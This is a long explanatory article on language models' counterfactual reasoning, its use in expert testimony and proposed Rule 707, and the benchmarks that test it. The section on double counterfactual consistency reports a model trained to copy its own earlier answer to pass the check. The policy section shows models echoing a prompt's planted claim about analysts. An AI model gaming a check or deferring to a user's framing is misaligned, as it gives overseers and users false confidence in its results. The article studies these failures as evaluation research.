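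In *EcoFactor v. Google* (2025), ten judges of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, considered whether the jury should have heard an expert testify that earlier licences showed companies agreeing to a particular royalty rate. Eight of them held that the testimony did not rest on sufficient facts or data, and ordered a new trial on damages. Each company had paid a lump sum, and two of the licences said that the sum was not a royalty based on sales. The rate appeared only in an introductory clause about what EcoFactor believed to be a reasonable royalty. The other two judges thought that the majority was deciding a factual dispute that belonged to the jury. The majority answered that the meaning of a contract is a question of law, and that these contracts could not be read as the expert read them. He could have testified that EcoFactor wanted the rate, but that is much weaker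 evidence of what Google would have agreed to pay.

*In re NFL Sunday Ticket* depended on a larger counterfactual change. National Football League teams had pooled their broadcasting rights, and viewers who wanted all the Sunday afternoon games from outside their area had to buy a package from the satellite company DirecTV. In June 2024 a Los Angeles jury awarded the subscribers $4.7 billion. One of their economists had modelled the but-for world on college football, where games became widely available on ordinary channels after the Supreme Court struck down a central television plan in 1984. Another had assumed that a second distributor would have competed with DirecTV.

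Judge Philip Gutierrez threw out the verdict that August and held that he should have excluded both economists' testimony. The first had not explained how the league's games would have reached viewers without an extra subscription. The second had not established what sort of company the other distributor would have been, or that it could have offered the games in the years in dispute. The jury had followed neither economist. It seems to have subtracted the $102.74 that subscribers paid on average from the package's list price of $294, which gives their discount, not an overcharge. The subscribers appealed.

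The plaintiffs could fairly complain, like the cinema owners in *Bigelow*, that the defendants had eliminated the market that would have supplied the evidence. But *Bigelow* allows for uncertainty in the amount of a loss, and the method of estimating that amount must still satisfy Rule 702. The college comparison was a real analogy, arguably better than many that courts have accepted, but it lacked an explanation of who would have bought the rights and why they would have shown the games at no extra charge.

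### Experts who consult a chatbot

An expert who relies on AI has to defend the tool along with the rest of the method. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, considers the American rules adequate for such testimony, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Several judges have now applied them.

*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute in Saratoga County, New York, over a trust that owned a property in the Bahamas. A beneficiary argued that the trustee should have sold the property years earlier, and his expert calculated what the proceeds would have earned in an investment fund. The expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his figures. When he testified, he could not remember what he had asked Copilot, or say what sources it had used or how it reached its answers.

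Judge Jonathan Schopf tried Copilot himself, asking what $250,000 invested in a named Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. On three court computers, it gave answers of about $949,000, about $948,000 and a little over $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but Schopf thought any variation called the tool's reliability into question, and he refused to "blindly accept as accurate" its calculations. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a hearing under the *Frye* test, which New York still uses.

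Copilot's answers varied because a chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, but the variation was the lesser problem. Anyone with a spreadsheet could have calculated the right answer from the fund's public past returns, and three similar answers from Copilot do not show that any of them was right. Copilot's arithmetic also had no bearing on the doubtful parts of the counterfactual, which were whether a prudent trustee would have sold in 2004, at what price, and whether the money would have gone into that fund.

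A federal judge in New York was more lenient in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a case about a tool whose head had come off its handle. The expert had asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach such a head, and its answer agreed with his. The judge let him testify because he had already written his report from decades of experience. This reasoning is sensible as long as nobody treats the agreement as extra evidence, since a chatbot that has learned from the same trade literature as the expert is not an independent second opinion.

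Judges have been harshest about invented references. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a case about Minnesota's ban on deepfakes in elections, the state's expert on misinformation had used a chatbot to help draft his declaration, which cited articles that do not exist. The judge excluded the declaration, although she accepted that he had made an honest mistake. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a Washington federal judge disposed of an entire suit over allegedly tainted food supplements after concluding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false citations from a chatbot. Opponents can catch a false citation by looking it up, but they have no such way to catch a false counterfactual, so a report's counterfactuals may deserve no more trust even if all its references are correct.

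The wording of a prompt can do more damage than a false citation. In 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. The gas had leaked from a degraded hose, but homeowners also sued 3M, accusing it of failing to service the gas detection system properly. The case against 3M therefore depends on a negative counterfactual, that the explosion would not have happened if the system had been properly serviced. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reports that 3M's expert had ChatGPT write significant portions of his report, asking it for "an exceptional expert witness report" in the company's defence that would show 3M to be "0% at fault". The plaintiffs put ChatGPT's share at more than 80%, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

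Experts have started from the desired conclusion before, but lawyers can rarely find out what a party told its expert to conclude. In this case, lawyers obtained the expert's prompts, which recorded the conclusion he started from, and questioned him about them. Anyone who receives a machine counterfactual should ask for the prompts too, because a model told to show that one party is blameless will usually produce an argument for that, whatever the facts.

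### Machine output without an expert: proposed Rule 707

In all of these cases, a human expert was available for questioning. Bellin sees a gap in the rules when there is no such expert. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Rule 702 does not clearly apply because the officer is not giving an expert opinion, and the officer cannot explain how ChatGPT produced the answer.

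The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that Furman chairs, has been working on AI since 2023. Its proposed Rule 707 would cover machine output that a party offers without an expert. If a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions, the machine output would have to meet them too. The committee chose a new rule because it had just amended Rule 702 and did not want to add a clause about machines to a general rule. The public could comment from August 2025 until 16 February 2026.

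The best argument for the rule is that a party should not be able to avoid scrutiny by replacing an expert witness with a machine. Suppose a company's economist could not defend an estimate of lost profits under Rule 702. Without Rule 707, the company might have an employee type the question into a chatbot and read out the answer. The jury would hear a weaker version of the same opinion from a source that nobody can cross-examine. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposal because AI output often functions like expert testimony. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

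Critics first objected to the wording of the published draft, which covered "machine-generated evidence". In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's aim but pointed out that this phrase, taken literally, includes a computer printout. It argued that the text would probably lead to more unreliable evidence at trial. Because a rule for admitting machine opinions without an expert can look like an invitation to offer them, some commenters wanted to require an expert every time. One commenter, in the packet that U.S. Courts published for a January hearing, objected to borrowing Rule 702 at all, because each judge would have to adapt its language about human expertise to algorithms. Others thought there was no problem to solve yet.

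Furman notes that separate standards for machines would create a new problem, because the same output would face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it. The argument that the rule is premature is weaker now that experts use chatbots so freely, although the ordinary rules were enough in the reported cases. The committee rightly accepted the complaint about the rule's breadth.

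On 7 May 2026 the committee produced a narrower version that covers only artificial intelligence. It requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The definition of artificial intelligence is still broad: any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which arguably includes a spreadsheet that projects next year's sales.

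In the draft note to the rule, the committee advises judges to ask, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how it works

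If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

A counterfactual from a language model would be hard to admit under this version. Nobody can fully trace how such a model reaches an answer, so the party offering the counterfactual would have to rely on an error rate. The model's error rate on medical diagnoses or contract law would not be enough, because those are different tasks. The closest validation would come from testing the model on questions that experiments have already answered, provided it had not been exposed to the results. The party would still have to argue that the case at hand resembles those experiments.

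The advisory committee did not send the new draft out for comment. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises it, also left the rule for further study, according to Proskauer's timeline. The advisory committee planned to ask technologists and lawyers in the autumn whether it needed a rule.

That meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. It opened with a panel on deepfakes, for which the committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c). *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes panellists from OpenAI and Meta warning that people cannot reliably detect deepfakes. However, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a party challenge a recording or image as a deepfake. The meeting did not revive Rule 707. Bellin's abstract, published the same day, describes the federal proposal as not having survived public comment. Officials are "inching toward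 mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

The revised rule would need a new round of public comment. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 took effect a little over two years after it was published for comment, so even if the committee published a new draft in August 2027, it would be unlikely to bind any court before December 2029. Bellin would fill the gap with hearsay law, which generally excludes statements made outside court because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made them. The committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because no procedure could make a machine available for cross-examination. Until one view prevails, a federal judge who is given a chatbot's opinion without an expert has to rely on general rules on relevance, authenticity and unfair prejudice, none of which was written to test whether a prediction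 is sound.

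## How language models answer counterfactual questions

A language model answers a what-if question the same way it answers any other. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. After "If the regulator had inspected the plant more often, there would have been", it might give "fewer" a probability of 85% and "no" a probability of 5%. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, therefore describes a model as a family of probability distributions over answers, one for each prompt. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers, as happened when a New York judge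 tried Copilot.

This procedure allows the model to work out causes and effects but does not require it to. Training may have shaped the model's adjustable values to reflect causes as well as word patterns. The model can also write down intermediate results, because each token it writes becomes input for the ones that follow. For example, if it writes that a plant had six more incidents than average, it can use that number a few lines later. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

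It is fairly easy to check a counterfactual about how the model itself would have answered a different prompt. Beckers argues that we can simply run the model on that prompt enough times to estimate the probabilities of its answers. Other researchers also want to repeat the original random draws, which requires access to the model's internals. Beckers's method is enough for most users. For example, anyone could take the request that 3M's expert gave ChatGPT, remove the instruction to find the company blameless, and run it again.

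### Causal parrots

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called language models "causal parrots". They argued, according to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), that models sometimes seem to reason about causes because they recite the many causal facts in their training text, without inferring anything. A model that has read thousands of times that smoking causes lung cancer can say that a smoker would probably have stayed healthy without cigarettes, even if it knows nothing about lungs. If this is right, models should do well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. There is some evidence for this from a 2024 test built from news published after the models were trained, in which even the best models did significantly worse on the new causal questions.

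*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that models must have inferred general relationships, including causal ones, because they succeed with sequences of words they have never seen. It proposes that models infer these relationships through variational induction, which means comparing cases in which circumstances vary to find out what makes a difference. It also argues that if the training text is well chosen, its structure matches the structure of the world. That condition is hard to meet for counterfactuals about policy, because people write about the effects of tariffs or inspections partly to win arguments.

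High scores on everyday counterfactual questions cannot show whether a language model is reasoning or repeating what it learned from text. A 2024 study reported 92% accuracy on counterfactuals, but according to *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), it relied on commonsense and synthetic scenarios, and a model could have learned the commonsense answers from text without reasoning. *RAudit* (2026) describes the debate as still open. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking about invented worlds, where a model has no memorized answer to repeat and a computer can work out the correct one.

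### Invented worlds with known answers

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions about nonsense words. In one, slightly shortened here, Nuv causes Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog. Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv.

Wrox would occur without Nuv, so the correct answer is yes. Without Nuv there is no Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog, so Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow. In one failed attempt, the model dropped the words "absence of" when it listed the causes, concluded that without Druk there would be no Plog, and answered no. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference answered 200 of the questions with an average accuracy of about 98%, but needed four hours.

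Chen and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, on questions where half of the right answers are "yes", so guessing scores 50%. When asked directly, nine scored between 40% and 53%, and some gave the same answer to nearly every question. The table shows five of the ten models, with accuracy rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Model | Asked directly | Told to set out the causes first | Connected to causal software | Guided procedure |
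|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 49 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 60 | 47 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 76 | 51 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68 | 71 | 53 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 74 | 49 | 92 |

The guided procedure in the last column is a prompt with worked examples that tells the model to list the causal rules, work through Pearl's three steps, and then check each result against the rules. The large gain shows that the better models could already carry out the individual steps. But they might not choose this method unprompted, and someone who types a what-if question into a chatbot relies on them to do so.

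Newer models do much better on an older test of the same kind, CLadder, a 2023 program that generates causal questions and their answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of its questions correctly with reasoning switched on, but also that many of the questions have a shortcut. A typical question gives the probability of an outcome with and without some condition, then asks whether bringing about the condition would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer in CLadder, but it would give the wrong one for the regulated and unregulated plants in the invented country.

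A random forest, a simple program that combines many yes-or-no rules, reached 87% on CLadder using only surface features such as the first two numbers and the presence of certain words. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

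Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the test in their training data. This explanation is convincing for most of CLadder's question types, but less so for those that ask for a counterfactual in a world with fixed rules. The random forest scored 49% on these questions, no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 70% without reasoning and 94% with it. The surface features that Clarke and colleagues identified cannot explain GPT-5.5's scores.

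They also gave CounterBench to the newer models and asked for one-word answers. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%. These models still seem able to follow the rules, since the much older GPT-4o reached 89% on the same questions with guidance. The low scores may be due to CounterBench's chains, which are longer than CLadder's, to the format, or to how the models read the rules, but accuracy figures alone can't show which. CounterBench also has shortcuts, since a random forest scored 79% on it. The newest models can probably apply stated rules to an invented world, but whether they do depends heavily on how they are asked.

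Another sign of this, described in *Selective Enforcement of Order-Invariant Causal Reasoning in Language Models*, is that the order in which a prompt states causal facts can change a model's conclusion. The order shouldn't matter, because "A causes B, and B causes C" means the same as "B causes C, and A causes B".

### Which step goes wrong

In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested each step of a counterfactual separately. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 11 data sets of text, images, mathematics and code. In one of their examples, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied nine hours a week and scored 85. The hours of study are a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome.

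The models had to do four things:

1. Identify the variables: the tutoring, the family's income, the hours of study and the exam score.
2. Draw the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect.
3. Say which variable the question changes, and to what.
4. Work out the new value of the mediator and of the outcome.

At each step, Yang and colleagues gave the model the correct answers to the earlier steps, so that one mistake would not affect later steps. They scored most steps with F1, which falls when a model leaves out right answers or adds wrong ones, and a perfect score is 100. Models mostly scored above 90 on drawing the graph, and they usually recognised what the question changed. They had far more trouble working out the consequences. Averaged over the 11 data sets, GPT-5 scored 77 on the new outcome, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59 and Llama 4 Scout scored 49. Finding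 the mediator in the original case was about as hard for GPT-5 and Gemini, which averaged 74 and 59.

The high score for drawing graphs is less impressive than it looks, because the arrows follow almost automatically once a model is told which variables are the cause, the mediator and the outcome. In a real dispute, nobody provides that information. Some of the errors with mediators may come from the answer key. In one example, a marathon runner collapses and the expected mediator is dehydration. A model that explored several lines of reasoning loses marks for answering "overexertion", which many doctors would accept.

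Even so, Chen and colleagues also found that models were weak at working out consequences. When told to set out the causes first, models made 86% of their remaining errors in the inference, after correctly identifying the causal relationships. Checking only whether a machine counterfactual names sensible causes will therefore miss the step where these models most often failed.

### Premises that contradict the record

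A counterfactual question assumes something contrary to fact, so a model has to set aside some of what it learned in training and keep the rest. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must ignore the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

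One study gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (with its reasoning mode on) premises about cause and effect, each followed by a yes-or-no question. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes floods, accuracy was at least 90%. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy named Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level.

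Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 counterfactual examples. This raised accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions. To find out why, they trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts. Fine-tuning taught these models the shortcut of repeating whatever the premise mentioned, even when the premise was irrelevant to the question. Models trained on counterfactuals from the start learned to answer nearly all of them correctly. The difficulty may therefore come from how developers train models rather than from what this kind of network can represent.

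Part of the failure may also come from ambiguous questions. The question "If rain made deserts expand, would it help cacti grow?" depends on whether these deserts are still dry, just as the answer about Caesar in Korea depends on which facts we keep, so a person might reasonably hesitate too. The failure still matters for anyone who uses a model to estimate damages. If a model is asked what Apple would have charged without its restrictions, its answer may drift towards 30% because its training data repeatedly gives that as Apple's actual rate. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* reports a similar problem with real policies, where models can use causal knowledge but fail when they have to override an intuitive answer.

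In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift in longer answers. They gave six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so another model, GPT-5.4, scored each response on whether its causal links held together and whether it covered the mechanisms it should. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59. GPT-5.5 strayed from the premise in 15% of its weak answers, while the other models did so in 30% to 39% of theirs. For every model, gaps in the causal chain were more common than straying from the premise, and they appeared in about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers.

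The scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges. But they measure an account's coherence, and a coherent account can be false, as Levy's and Lebow's opposing conclusions about the First World War show. GPT-5.4 and the top-ranked model have the same developer, which is a reason to trust the list of common failures more than the ranking.

### Making a change and undoing it

*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called double counterfactual consistency, which needs no answer key. The model answers a question, answers it again with one thing changed, and then answers it a third time with the change reversed. The first and third answers should match. Lin and colleagues used the test to measure models. They also used it to improve them, by discarding a response and trying again until the two answers matched, which took about four attempts on average.

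They tested the method on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. It substantially improved accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added "what if" condition, although the Qwen models did better without the worked examples that the others received. On altered computer programs, it helped the Llama models but made the Phi and Qwen models worse. On ordinary school mathematics problems, it did little or no better than worked examples alone.

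Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. When Lin and colleagues looked at failures, they often found that the model had not managed to reverse its own change. But a model can pass with a wrong counterfactual. The plant had 46 incidents with 5 inspections and would have had 36 with 10. A model that answers 46, then 30, then 46 passes, even though the second answer should be 36. A model that ignores the change and answers 46 all three times also passes.

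In the usual version of the test, the model's first answer is also still in its context when it gives the third, so it can copy the first. One model learned to do this when Lin and colleagues deliberately trained it for too long with matching answers as the reward. Asking the three questions separately, and passing on only the previous answer each time, prevents this copying, but it takes more computing and still doesn't check the middle answer.

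### Writing and running a causal model

Many chatbots can write a short program and run it. For the same plant, Pearl's three steps take three lines:

```
u = 46 - (50 - 2 * 5)            # infer the background: u = 6
inspections = 10                 # change the variable
incidents = 50 - 2 * inspections + u    # recompute: 36
```

The computer does the arithmetic, so it gives 36 every time and cannot drop a "not" partway through a chain of causes. A reader can also see each assumption and change it. For example, if each inspection prevented one incident instead of two, the plant would have had 41 incidents. A confidently worded paragraph that gives only the final number has none of these advantages.

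The program can still be wrong. If the model leaves out the first line and sets u to zero, the program will reliably return the wrong answer, 30. Two runs of the model may also produce different programs, as happened with the AI agents that analysed the same stock-market data.

Connecting a model to causal software did not help in *CounterBench*. Each model had to classify the question, translate the rules into the software's format and submit them. As the table shows, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the better models were far more accurate when they reasoned in words. The result shows that correct software does not help if the model gives it the wrong problem, but it is weak evidence about current models, because Chen and colleagues tested old ones and had to rebuild the software from a published description.

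Some newer systems relieve the language model of a task that models do badly. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) puts the causal graph in a separate summary, so the model does not have to reconstruct it from its own prose. The agent in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* never uses the language model to choose between rival causal graphs. But a what-if question about a real plant also needs a number for how many incidents an inspection prevents. If the user does not supply that number, the model has to, and the program will run equally smoothly whatever the number is.

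## How well language models predict the effects of real policies

Economists have published estimates of what many real policies did, so researchers can check a language model's predictions against them. In most tests, the model predicts only the direction of the effect, and researchers report sign accuracy, the share of cases in which a forecaster correctly says whether an effect is positive, negative or absent. The published answer is itself an estimate, and other competent economists might have reached a different one from the same data.

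### Forty well-known policies

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, by the independent researcher Yanjie He, tests models on 40 cases from economics and social science, most of them policies. The cases include a minimum wage rise in New Jersey, Australia's gun buyback and the release of violent films, and each has at least one peer-reviewed study of its effect. Fourteen of the questions have yes-or-no answers. The other 26 are about what would have happened to an outcome without the policy, and the possible answers are "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change". In May 2026 Yanjie He put every question to four models, ten times with each of five prompts, which gave 8,000 answers.

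The models answered 79.6% of the 40 questions correctly, but the 14 yes-or-no questions make that figure misleadingly high. The correct answer to all 14 is "no", so always answering "no" would give a perfect score. The models scored 98.7% on these and 69.3% on the other 26 questions, which had three possible answers. "No significant change" is never the correct answer to those 26, so guessing between the other two would score 50% on average. Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got 63% to 65% of all 40 questions right.

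GPT-5.2 scored far higher than the other models, with 96.3% overall and 94.3% on the three-way questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.8% overall, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%. On the three-way questions, GPT-4.1 scored 51.7%, barely better than a coin flip.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more than the choice of model:

| What the prompt added to the question | Accuracy on three-way questions |
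|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53% |
| A request to think step by step | 93% |
| A template for listing mechanisms and confounding factors | 94% |
| A claim that some analysts see no effect | 34% |

The last prompt cited invented analysts whose view always favored a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 must still have answered correctly most of the time, because its 94.3% average over the five prompts requires a score of at least 71% on this one. The other three models must then have averaged about 22% or less. An official who mentions the department's own view in a prompt may therefore get an analysis that repeats it. The econometrician prompt also lowered accuracy, and about two-thirds of the wrong answers under it were "no significant change".

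When Yanjie He asked each question ten times and took the most common answer, overall accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because a model that got a question wrong once usually gave the same wrong answer each time.

### Wrong about the policy or wrong about the question

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* sorts the cases by whether the published result is obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the three-way questions by 26.7 percentage points for obvious cases but by only 13.8 for counter-intuitive ones. Yanjie He attributes the difference to the models' failure to override intuition.

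The rest of the data fit this explanation poorly. Averaged over all prompts, the models scored 68.2% on the obvious three-way cases and 69% on the counter-intuitive ones. If intuition were the main obstacle, the obvious cases should have been much easier. It is also unclear which results count as surprising, because the three people who predicted the outcomes agreed only weakly, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

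Some of the errors may come from the wording of the questions. In one experiment, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. The question is what would have happened to lateness if the policy had *not* been implemented, so the correct answer is "decrease". A model that has learned the experiment's result but reports the effect of the fines answers "increase" and is marked wrong. Only 39% of the answers to this question were correct, although the experiment is among the most cited in behavioural economics. On questions where the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease", as we would expect if models often described the effect of the policy instead of the effect of its absence. If so, step-by-step reasoning would help partly by letting the model work out the policy's effect first and then reverse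 it.

It is also unclear what "increase" is relative to. The expected answer for California's 1988 tobacco programme is "increase", presumably because people would have smoked more without the programme than they did with it. But smoking was falling across the United States, so it would probably still have fallen without the programme, only more slowly, which makes "decrease" a fair answer too. Asking every question in both directions would show how many of the errors come from the wording. Until someone does that, the low scores are weak evidence that models misunderstand the policies. Someone who wants the counterfactual is safer asking what the policy did and reversing the answer.

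### When a related study points the wrong way

People assessing a new policy often have a study of a similar policy elsewhere. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, tested how language models use such a study. They used language models to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting and one of four results (positive, negative, no significant effect, or mixed). Three economists, two of them from the research team, approved 87% of a sample of findings that had passed filtering.

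Given only the setting, the treatment and the outcome measured, the best of 19 models predicted about 84% of the results correctly. Lee and colleagues then assembled 415 pairs of related findings and gave each model the first result before asking for the second. In one pair, the models were told that a higher subsidy had increased insurance take-up in Jiangxi, China, then asked about a subsidised insurance exchange in Massachusetts. The table gives average accuracy across the 19 models.

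| What the model received | Related finding had the same sign (291 pairs) | Related finding had a different sign (124 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| No other finding | 83% | 56% |
| An unrelated finding | 79% | 52% |
| The related finding | 88% | 44% |

The related finding improved accuracy when the two effects agreed and reduced it when they differed. In the pairs where they differed, average accuracy fell to 44.27%, nearly 12 points below the models' accuracy with no finding supplied. An unrelated finding did less harm, so the extra text was not the main problem. Following a related study is reasonable in general, since copying its sign gives the right answer in 70% of all the pairs. But a person who supplies a study from China usually wants to know whether it applies to their particular case.

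Accuracy varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6% of the misleading pairs right, Claude Opus 4.6 got 66.1% and GPT-4o got 33.9%. When Lee and colleagues replaced the sign of the related finding with a false one, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 87.7%, while the average across all models was below 60%. Most of the tested models therefore tend to copy a precedent, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that developers can largely remove this weakness.

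The same three economists answered ten questions of each type. On the misleading pairs, they scored 47.2%, while the closed models (those that can't be downloaded) scored 36.3% on the same questions. When the supplied sign was false, the economists scored 23.3% and the closed models 50.3%. These figures show only that the task is hard for people too, because there were so few questions and many were outside the economists' fields.

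Models had the most trouble with findings of no effect, which they identified correctly only 19.16% of the time, compared with 78% for positive effects. A model asked whether a programme will work is therefore likely to predict some effect, even if the programme will do nothing that researchers could detect. Part of this failure is unavoidable, because whether a study finds a significant effect depends on its size as well as on the policy. A small positive effect may be significant in a study of 30,000 people but not in one of 300.

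Models also rarely answer "unknown" when they lack information. When Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting and offered "unknown" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for only 7% of economics questions and 9% of finance questions.

### Do the errors lean in a political direction?

On some questions, economists' expectations depend on their general view of government. For example, someone who trusts markets expects a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while someone who favours intervention may expect hiring not to fall. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies 1,056 such contested findings in the same collection. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of them and the market-oriented one in 371.

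Of 20 models, 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. The accuracy gap averaged 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones. Across all models, it averaged about 20 points in health care and 1 point in trade.

These gaps overstate the political lean, because the two groups of findings differ in size. Suppose a model makes 125 mistakes in each direction. It gets 382 of the 507 interventionist results right, or 75%, and 246 of the 371 market-oriented ones, or 66%. The gap is 9 points even though the mistakes are evenly split. Lee and colleagues report that errors towards intervention outnumbered errors towards markets by only 2.3% of all errors among closed models and 7.3% among open models. The accuracy gap remained when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty, but that doesn't establish that political lean caused it, because a model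 that has learned from the literature that interventionist results are somewhat more common will still do worse on market-oriented ones.

There is better evidence of a real bias in particular models. In two versions of Qwen 3, an open Chinese model, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant widened the accuracy gap from about 10 points to 20 in one and from about 12 to 16 in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, among the most recent models in the test, were all slightly more accurate when the evidence favoured markets. A user of a current model therefore has little reason to assume a bias in either direction. But if an official's model does worse when the evidence favours markets, whatever the cause, its errors will not cancel out over a series of decisions about, say, health care.

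### Remembering results or predicting them

A model trained on a study can report its result without predicting anything. The studies in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* were all prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data, so GPT-5.2 may have scored 96.3% mostly by recalling results. Yanjie He argues that recall doesn't explain the models' accuracy, since accuracy did not rise with the number of citations. But that comparison is between famous studies and very famous ones, so it can't show how well the models would predict results that weren't in their training data.

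Inflation forecasts show how much a language model's recall of past events can distort a test. Economists often check a forecasting method quickly by running it on the past, using only the information available at the time. This is hard to do with a language model, because it has been trained on text about what happened next. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) found that ChatGPT forecast American inflation about as well as standard methods in such tests, but that most of its forecasts collected in real time were inaccurate and out of date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested for the same problem by putting false dates in the prompt, and every modern model they tried showed signs of using later information.

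It is less clear whether models recall published findings when they predict policy effects. In one check for *EconCausal*, Lee and colleagues asked models to identify the paper behind a question. Closed models gave the correct title, journal and at least one author 22.7% of the time, and open models 0.6%. Identifying the paper was not reliably associated with answering the question correctly, although a model can learn a finding without being able to identify its source.

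The researchers also tested the models on 101 pairs in which the second paper appeared after August 2025. Average accuracy was 72.2%, close to the 74.8% on the original pairs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 76.4% to 55.4%. The newer questions may have been harder for these two models. Economists also often circulate drafts long before the official publication date, so the models may have seen some of the newer results in training. Memory seems to help some models but not to account for most of their accuracy.

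### Trials with results the models had not seen

Researchers can rule out recall by asking a model to predict the results of experiments that became public only after developers finished collecting its training data. They can also ask it to predict the size of an effect, which is much harder than predicting whether the effect is positive or negative.

Older models were bad at predicting the size of effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* that used GPT-4 to simulate how people would respond in 70 American survey experiments. The model ranked the treatments well, but the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone.

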